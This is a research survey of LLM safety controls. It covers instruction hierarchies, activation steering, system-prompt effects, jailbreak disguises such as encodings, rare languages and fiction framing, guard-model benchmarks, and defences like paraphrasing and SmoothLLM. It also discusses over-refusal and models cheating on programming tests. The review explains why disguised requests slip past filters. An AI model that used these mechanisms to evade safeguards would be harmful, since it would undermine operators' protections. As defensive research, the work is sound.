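$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for a poem, the model writes an English poem. If the user asks for French, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the request for French. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks like this while a second model, without safety training, searched for messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break the system prompt's rule. They kept the tasks easy and graded them with a program, so that the model could earn a reward only by ranking the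 instructions correctly. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, to discourage blanket refusal.

Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The trained model did slightly worse on two other measures. It won 66% of chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 71% for the original, and a score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

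*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, is the newest broad test and gives a better picture of current models than Geng and colleagues could. It tested 32 model configurations five times each. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. They were best at staying on permitted topics (93.8%) and surprisingly bad at obeying a ban on all tool use (53.2%).

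McCauley and colleagues also varied how strictly the system prompt stated its rule. The plain version contained only the rule, the firm version added an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, and the scripted version also included instructions on how to refuse.

| Model | Plain rule | Firm rule | Firm rule with scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
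| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

A sentence or two of firmer wording raised scores by 15 points on average, a large gain for so little work. A model passed only if it kept the rule and also refused in the prescribed way, so the drop in the last column does not show that the script made models break the rule more often.

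Models that resisted conflicting instructions from users did not always resist those in tool outputs. When the conflicting instruction arrived inside an email or a web page, average compliance with the rightful instruction was 69.6%. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% when the conflicting instruction came from a user and 61.2% when it came from a tool output, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction hidden in a tool output.

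*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested harder conflicts, with up to twelve levels of priority in one message, as might happen when an AI agent works for a whole organisation. The best models got fewer than half the tasks right, but the scoring was strict. A model failed a task if it missed any instruction that should take priority, and the non-coding tasks had about 13 of these each. A model that followed each one 93% of the time, independently, would pass only $0.93^{13} \approx 39\%$ of those tasks. More worrying for operators, changing only the notation for the priority levels lowered the scores of frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than eight points.

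Language models often grade the answers in studies like these, and their grading can be unreliable. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models, when comparing two answers, tend to pick the one that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. On one group of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. McCauley and colleagues avoided comparisons and gave each judge a detailed marking scheme. The judge's verdicts matched human ones on all 300 answers they checked.

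### Prompting and activation steering

Since prompts are unreliable, an operator with access to a model's internals might prefer to change its activations directly. The main comparison of the two approaches is *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It tested how well each could make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work a given concept into their answers to ordinary requests. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three. This mean is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that included the concept but was gibberish would score zero.

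Prompting beat every form of activation steering in the test. It averaged about 0.9, against about 0.5 for the best steering method, which was the paper's own. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret, scored below 0.2. The test suited prompting because no user in it argued with the system prompt. Activation steering has the advantage that a user can't contradict an activation vector.

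A user can weaken it by accident or design, however. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, steered five models towards personas such as conscientiousness, then searched for small changes to the questions, mostly synonyms and typos, that would undo the effect. They measured the steering by the change it makes in the log-odds of the intended answer:

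$$\Delta LD(x; v) = LD_{\text{steered}}(x; v) - LD_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The share of questions on which $\Delta LD$ was still positive fell by up to 64%. The layer that looked best for steering also moved by up to 17 layers when Le and Le chose it from altered questions.

These results are less bad than they look. The changes came from a deliberate search, and ordinary typos would presumably do less damage. Le and Le also stress that the probability of the intended answer fell to around 0.25 or less, but their search stopped as soon as it dropped below 0.3, so almost any successful attack would have produced a figure near that. The steering had also often achieved little to begin with. In one typical case, it raised the probability from 0.81 to 0.88, and the altered question then lowered it to 0.23. That fall is far larger than the gain from steering, so much of it must come from the model's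 own sensitivity to wording.

Another difficulty is that a vector that strengthens refusal also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Conditional steering applies the vector only when a gate detects a request that needs it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, build their gate from examples of such requests. They find the few directions $V$ in which the examples' activations vary most, and for a new request with activation $h$ they compute

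$$s = \frac{\lVert V^\top (h-\mu)\rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the examples' average. A value near 1 means that the request differs from the average in the same ways as the examples do. Above a threshold, the system steers at full strength, and below it the strength falls off quickly. It then mixes several stored vectors to suit the request, because a false claim and a jailbreak need different corrections.

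These gates are request classifiers that work on the model's internal state, and they make the same two kinds of error. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tried two earlier gates on material that had played no part in building them. One flagged many harmless maths problems. The other missed many harmful prompts. Their own gate averages, over all $L$ layers, how closely the request's activation lines up with a "refusal direction" $v$:

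$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\big(h^l(x), v^l\big)$$

If $s$ is positive, the system starts by pushing the model towards refusal and gradually shifts towards explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative. A quarter of the way through the maximum length, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards alternatives has grown by half. Kwon and colleagues found that their gate separated harmless from harmful requests more consistently than the other two. But the gate estimates whether the model is inclined to refuse, so it may miss a disguised request that doesn't trigger that inclination.

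### Claude with and without its usual prompt

These experiments mostly use prompts that researchers wrote for them. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results for a real product. Anthropic asked its models the same questions both through the developer API without a system prompt and in the configuration of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The questions covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Half of the test measured how often a model responded harmlessly to a harmful request, and the other half measured over-refusal, the refusal of sensitive requests that are fine to answer.

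| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

For Fable 5, the claude.ai configuration cut the rate of harmful responses from 3.06% to 1.49% and raised over-refusal from almost nothing to about one request in 200. Per 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 sensitive but harmless ones, it prevents 157 harmful responses and adds 48 wrong refusals. The added refusals outnumber the prevented harmful responses when sensitive but harmless requests are more than about 3 times as common as harmful ones. This break-even ratio is about 9 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and close to 1 to 1 for Sonnet 4.6, which had the worst tradeoff. These ratios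 count a harmful response and a wrong refusal equally, although a harmful response can matter much more.

The system prompt may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and the fallback to another model active, and notes that classifier settings differ between products. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but ran without these safeguards, scored 97.09% without a system prompt, within the margin of error of Fable 5's 96.94%. The classifiers therefore seem to have had little effect on these questions through the API, but they could have had more in claude.ai if the settings there were stricter. Anthropic also used a near-final version of the prompt, so the figures reflect the setup in early June.

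The largest effects appeared in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which another model played the user:

| Model | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessors. Anthropic's reviewers found that it suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, a kind of advice that clinicians dispute. It also applied diagnostic labels that the user had not mentioned. Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt before release to address these faults, and both became less common. The new prompt was less effective at stopping the model from agreeing that self-harm works as a way of coping, and Anthropic is considering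 further training for this.

An improvement from 58% to 96% is too large to be noise, but Anthropic wrote the new instructions after its own tests revealed the faults. The prompt may do less well on problems that nobody has noticed yet. Yu and colleagues' theorem about tuning a prompt on a few examples is a reason to expect this. The new instructions also apply only on claude.ai. Developers who use the API get the original behaviour unless they write similar instructions, as Anthropic encourages them to do.

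### Modes learned in training

A prompt works better if training has prepared the model for it. The control codes of Keskar and colleagues marked where a text came from. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used tags to mark quality instead. An automatic scorer rated each piece of training text, for instance for toxicity. Pieces that passed a threshold got a "good" tag in front, and the rest got a "bad" tag. The model learned to predict text given its tag. In use, the operator starts every answer with the "good" tag.

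Unlike deleting the bad text, this method lets the model learn from it, including what bad text looks like. In small models of about 124 million parameters, it reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten with little loss of ability. It also worked better than ordinary training followed by a correction at the end. The model in effect has a good mode and a bad mode, and the operator relies on nobody being able to select the bad one.

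Two tags are too coarse when operators have different rules. A games studio may want violent scenes that a school would not. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, trained a model to follow a safety policy written in plain language in its system prompt. They paired requests with many policies, generated several answers to each pairing, and had a judge model check whether each answer contained anything the policy forbade and whether it addressed the question. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, in which the same answer could be better under one policy and worse under another.

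They scored the result with

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i s_i$$

where $h_i$ is the helpfulness of answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if the answer obeys the policy and $-1$ if it doesn't. A refusal earns nothing, and a helpful answer that breaks the policy costs as much as a permitted one gains. The trained model did better than one that merely received the policy as a prompt. The scheme is only as safe as the control over who writes the policy, so they proposed that the provider should review policies and that end users should not be able to change them. It also depends on the model ranking the system prompt above the user, which the models Geng and colleagues tested often failed to do.

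Reasoning modes are the trained modes that most people have used. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that can either reason at length before answering or answer at once. The developers first trained it to reason, then trained it on a mixture of examples. Some examples had a short flag that turns on reasoning and a written-out chain of thought, while others had the opposite flag and an empty space where the reasoning would go. The developers also taught the model to follow the most recent flag when a conversation contains several. A user can switch modes by typing a few characters, without changing the model's weights.

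Alibaba gave up this design a few months later and released separate models for the two modes. Other companies still combine both modes in one model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 work with reasoning on or off, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 always reason.

In all these methods, the model is used with the same prompt it was trained with. Inoculation prompting deliberately removes that prompt after training. It is meant for training data that mixes a desirable trait with an undesirable one. As a simple example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish. When they removed that line after training, the model wrote in capitals but mostly in English.

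The likely explanation is that training changes a model most on examples to which it gives a low probability. The training loss on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would cheat on a programming task 1% of the time. An example of cheating then has a loss of about 4.6. If adding an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to about 0.2, and the model has little left to learn from the example about cheating in general. Using a prompt to keep a behaviour out of the weights in this way, known as inoculation, is nearly the reverse of the context distillation of Askell and colleagues, which moves the effect of a prompt into the weights.

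Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on practical problems, including programs that pass their tests by cheating. Models trained with a request to cheat in the prompt cheated less once the request was removed, and still learned the legitimate skill. The prompts that most strongly provoked the bad behaviour before training tended to work best, which gives developers an easy way to choose one before training. But the developer has to know which behaviour to name in the prompt. Since the training ties the behaviour to a prompt, an attacker who writes a similar prompt may also be able to bring it back.

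### Whether safety holds in every mode

There is good evidence that the same model can behave differently in different configurations. The self-harm results are the clearest case, because the same weights behaved appropriately in 58% of conversations in one configuration and 96% in another. The consumer configuration isn't always safer. In long conversations that tested child safety, it raised Fable 5's score from 88% to 96% and Opus 4.8's from 89% to 96%, but Sonnet 4.6's fell from 92% to 85%. The margins of error for Sonnet 4.6 just touch, so the fall could be chance, but an operator would be unwise to assume so.

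A model's rank can also change with the task. Of the five models in Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, Sonnet 4.6 had the best score without a system prompt. But as a programming agent in Claude Code, with that product's system prompt, it refused 76.6% of malicious requests, the lowest rate of four models. Mythos 5 refused 90.3% and Opus 4.8 refused 95.2%. The requests were different and probably harder, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from the chat test, but the change in order suggests that a good result in chat poorly predicts behaviour as an agent.

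Much less is known about reasoning modes. For Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic averages the results with reasoning on and off, which would hide any difference between the two. Reasoning also adds a risk that direct answers don't have, because users can see a summary of it. In a small number of child-safety tests, Mythos 5's summary contained sensitive material that the final answer had correctly left out, so a check of the answer alone would have missed it.

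## Experiments on requests in disguised form

Most of the tests above used requests in plain language. In most of the tests below, researchers disguised harmful requests to see whether safety-trained models and classifiers would still recognise them.

### Five kinds of disguise

Users can disguise a request by encoding it, spelling it unusually, or translating it into a language in which models have seen little text. They can also rewrite a question as another type of document, or add a fictional or professional framing that appears to give a good reason for asking. Another method is to spread the request over several turns, so that no single message contains all of it.

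Encoded requests are hard to catch because a program can't judge text it can't decode. Requests framed as fiction or professional work are readable, but they are hard to catch because novelists and chemists send similar ones sincerely.

### Why safety training misses them

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. To test this, they gave GPT-4 rules about writing style that are hard to obey while refusing, and it answered 25% of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed the rules, it answered none, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text.

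The other cause, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can read. This leaves the model vulnerable to requests in forms that it can read but in which it has not learned to refuse. A more capable model can read more forms, so the gap grows unless safety training covers them too.

Wei and colleagues' results on encoded text fit this account. When the 32 requests were in plain language, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. With the most effective version of a common encoding, they answered 34% and 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests because it couldn't decode the text. Its replies were unclear 91% of the time, and it also failed on a harmless encoded request.

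The 32 requests came from red teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developers had already worked on requests like them. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Claude resisted nearly all role-play attacks, presumably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play.

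This evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of commercial models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are not sufficiently understood.

Later work on small models supports the point about reading ability. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three simple alterations of the text succeeded only 1.3% of the time on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The rate may be low because the models could not read the altered text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models tested could decode one of the same ciphers.

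### A filter that reads less than the model

A request classifier has the same problem. If $C$ is the set of forms it can judge, an attacker can use any form in $M$ but not in $C$. The smaller the classifier, the wider this gap tends to be. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. (Ball and colleagues' time-lock puzzles are an extreme case of the same gap.)

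Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised guard products with general models that they simply asked whether a request was harmful. The specialised guards often failed completely on requests disguised by changing characters. LLM Guard recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught no plainly worded harmful requests in nine of eleven categories, so it had evidently learned to recognise the form of attacks rather than harmful content. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful requests whether or not they were disguised, with a false positive rate of 1.5%.

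Recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it had classified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Competing objectives explains these failures better than mismatched generalisation does, since the models could read the requests and identify the harm. Asking a model to classify a request before answering it could therefore be an easy improvement.

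### Counting useful answers

Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. Many papers counted anything that wasn't a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that such counting greatly overstates success. When they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, they found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

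Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prohibited questions with checkable answers. A judge model scores each response:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of "specific" and "convincing" are rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that isn't a refusal and is rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores $(0.25+0.75)/2 = 0.5$. If the score only counted non-refusals, both this answer and gibberish would get full marks.

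Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate responses and compared automated scores with the resulting 1,361 human scores. A search for refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on two sets of human-labelled English answers. StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 89.5% of answers in one set and 93.0% in the other. Only JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one, did better, at 92.3% and 95.2%.

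Most of the 37 attacks that Souly and colleagues tested scored low. But the best attack for each question, chosen after scoring, averaged 0.95 to 0.99 on the three models. Choosing this way is more realistic here than it was for personas, because an attacker can try many disguises and keep an answer that looks useful.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Souly and colleagues suspected that disguising a request makes a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. They gave disguised prohibited questions to a model without safety training, and disguised exam questions to GPT-4o. In both tests, the disguises that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

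Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless maths or biology questions, either by instruction or by training, and then attacked those restrictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. A version about unicorns and potions controlled for the odd wording. The jailbreak tax is

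$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the accuracy without the restriction, and JailUtil is the accuracy among answers that the attack obtained.

The worst of eight attacks reduced accuracy by up to 92% relative to the model's normal level, a loss called the tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems, so a 91% tax leaves it solving about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the tax reached 26%. Retraining a model to undo the restriction barely reduced accuracy, so the loss came from the attacks and not from the restriction. An attack's success rate did not reliably predict its tax, and the tax was no lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones.

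That last finding no longer seems to hold. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a study at Anthropic, tested 28 attacks on five Claude models using harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The two studies used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 attacks in the newer study relied on ciphers, which a more capable model decodes more reliably. In the earlier study, the attacks that reduced accuracy most had another model rewrite the request, and a more capable target can't recover information lost in the rewriting.

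Disguising requests still reduces models' performance on harder tasks. The Claude models lost an average of 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. But the strongest attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by trying ten ways of asking for each attack and keeping the best. Most of their attacks don't get past current classifiers. Still, they conclude that a developer shouldn't rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. This seems right, since the tax is smallest for the most capable models.

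### Less common languages

Translation was once among the simplest ways to disguise a harmful request. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in 2023, translating harmful requests into less common languages raised their success rate on one widely used model from under 1% to 79%. It also cites a 2024 study which found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in such languages as in common ones, even when the user wasn't trying to bypass safeguards.

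Newer results are mixed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. They used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the possible reasons for a failure:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

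The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is model $j$'s general safety $\theta_j$, adjusted for language $L$ by $\delta_{jL}$. The second is the sum of request $i$'s difficulty, the language's difficulty and a term $\tau_{iL}$ for requests that are unusually hard in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

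Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in the less common languages. These included all 16 versions of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the requests explained little of the difference. GPT models, by contrast, were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, though a few severe mistranslations distorted individual results. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also reports that translation alone no longer works well as a jailbreak, although spreading requests over several turns still often does.

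### Refusing the form instead of the harm

A model can score well on disguised harmful requests by refusing everything in that form. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, checked for this by altering the characters of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The four open models could read the altered text, and refused these shares of the requests:

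| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

An ordinary attack benchmark measures only how often models refuse harmful requests in altered form, and by that measure all four models look about equally safe. They differ in how much more often they refuse harmful requests than harmless ones. Altering the requests reduced this gap from 82 points to zero for Llama, while Qwen's was still 61. Mistral, which refused few harmful requests in plain language, looks safer under attack mostly because it refused more requests of every kind.

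The altered text came inside a standard message saying that it was encoded. When Zhang and colleagues put unaltered text inside the same message, they found that the message, not the altered characters, caused the loss on two of the four models. The result also depends on how the text is altered. With a different alteration, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

This is nearly the reverse of mismatched generalisation. The models' refusals extend to the new form, but their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones does not. The models are small, so the figures may not apply to frontier systems. Refusing all text in strange characters perhaps does little damage, since few people have an honest reason to send it, but refusing all text in a less common language would shut out everyone who speaks it.

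### How well guard models do

Guard models make the same mistake. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems, both specialised guards and general models used as guards. They applied 13 disguise techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, producing a set of 6,406 disguised requests. The techniques fall into three groups: changes to language or symbols, psychological framing, and structural tricks such as burying a request among innocent ones. They also used three external datasets.

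On plain requests, the specialised guards were excellent. Qwen3Guard, the best, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. Disguise changed the picture. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of disguised harmless requests, against 14.2% for general models. These are averages over the four sets of disguised requests, with the last column giving the difference:

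| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 58.6 |

Lakera Guard catches the most attacks but is the worst at telling them from harmless text. It flagged 82% of the harmless test prompts, but the rate would probably be lower for ordinary users, because few harmless messages resemble a jailbreak. Newer and larger general models mostly improved by flagging fewer harmless requests, without catching more harmful ones. Their median delay is also up to 37 times that of the specialised detectors. An operator could run a fast detector on everything and send only what it flags to a general model, but this would not catch attacks the detector missed.

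No usable guard in the benchmark reliably detected requests written in one visual kind of altered text, and the median detection rate for these was 11.6%. But Waibl and colleagues tested only the guards, so a model may not have understood or answered the requests that the guards missed. They also didn't test requests spread over several turns, which would require a guard to judge the whole conversation.

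Scores like these can also depend on how researchers made the test. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored 97% at spotting harmful requests, which was suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of them. After paraphrasing, the score fell to 94%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a much larger drop for Qwen3Guard, from 91% accuracy on public test prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. This is hard to reconcile with Qwen3Guard's first place in BELLS-O, where much of the material was also new. The 145 prompts may have been unusually difficult, or the public ones may have been in the guard's training data. In either case, an operator should test a guard on fresh examples from its own product.

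### Training guards on altered text

The obvious remedy is to put disguised text into the guard's training data. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes adding typing errors, changed characters, paraphrases and reordered sentences to training examples so that the guard would learn to ignore superficial differences. The harmless examples need the same treatment as the harmful ones. Otherwise the guard may learn to treat strange text as dangerous, which would produce the kind of false positives that Waibl and colleagues found.

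*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) gives scores for seven guards on clean and altered versions of the same test. Its own guard, trained partly on altered examples, scored 0.933 on clean text and 0.870 on altered text, the largest drop of the seven. It still tied for second on the altered version with 0.6 billion parameters, while the two guards that matched or beat it have 8 billion each. Qwen3Guard's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.896. The guards differ in size, data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of the altered examples. Measuring that benefit would require training the same guard with and without them.

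To handle requests in other languages, developers mostly translate English training data. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on translations into just 13, relying on what the guard learns in one language to carry over to similar ones. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. But *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English, so an operator who tests only in English will overestimate how well the guard protects users of other languages.

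## Experiments on rewriting prompts as a defence

Operators can also rewrite every request before it reaches the model, hoping to remove whatever made an attack work. Researchers published five well-known defences of this kind in 2023 and 2024. They tested these defences on models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna (an open chatbot built on Meta's Llama), and mostly against attacks that predated the defence.

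### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

One attack that worried researchers in 2023 used an automated search to find a short string of nonsense which, added to a harmful request, stopped a model from refusing. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, reasoned that such a string has to be exactly right to work. A second model that paraphrases the prompt should therefore lose the string but keep an honest user's meaning. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt and gave the target model only the paraphrase. The attack success rates were:

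| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Same requests without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. It could not protect the models beyond that, because the paraphrase still contained the harmful request. Alpaca answered almost every harmful request even without the attack, so paraphrasing helped it little, and only because ChatGPT sometimes declined to paraphrase.

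The defence needs an extra model call for every request, and it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%. ChatGPT occasionally answered the user's question instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

Retokenisation is a milder change. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging shorter pieces, and this defence skips a random share of the merges, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". With 40% of merges skipped, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also answered 11% of harmful requests that contained no attack, up from 6%. Its safety training evidently worked less well on unusual tokens. This is the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, but here the defence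 caused it. Vicuna's win rate in a test of ordinary answers fell from 54% to 48%.

Jain and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Their adaptive attack on retokenisation did no better overall than the original attack. Paraphrasing was more vulnerable. With full access to a paraphrasing model, they found an input that it rewrote as an attack string, though they expected this to be much harder if the model's weights were secret.

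### Perturbing copies and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on the same fragility. Their system makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a few percent of the characters in each at random, and has the model answer every copy. A judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the chance that the vote blocks the attack is

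$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With 11 copies, the defence blocks when at least six of them do. If each copy blocks with probability 0.8, the vote blocks with probability 0.99. If each copy blocks with probability 0.4, the vote blocks with probability 0.25, which is worse than using one copy.

The vote amplifies whichever side leads because averaging over more copies reduces the effect of chance. The expected share of blocking copies is $\alpha$ for any number of copies $N$, but the share's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. At $\alpha = 0.8$ with 11 copies, the standard deviation is 0.12, so the share would have to fall two and a half standard deviations below its average for the defence to lose the majority. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the expected share is below half, so the defence would win only by chance, about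 2% of the time with 101 copies.

The vote helps less when copies tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose each copy blocks 80% of attacks, but every copy blocks the same 80%. The vote then blocks 80% however many copies the system makes. In a less extreme case, half the attacks fail on every copy and the other half fail on each copy with independent probability 0.6. Each copy still blocks 80% on average, but an 11-copy vote blocks 88% of attacks, compared with 99% if the copies' failures were independent.

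Attacks written in ordinary language are likely to produce such correlations. Changing a few characters stops a nonsense string from working, but a persuasive paragraph remains persuasive, so every copy puts the same argument to the same model. Robey and colleagues' guarantee assumes that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its added string change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee instead.

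The original results fit this account. With more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of nonsense-string attacks from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of an attack in ordinary language on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it did far better on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also built an adaptive version of the nonsense-string attack and found it no stronger than the original.

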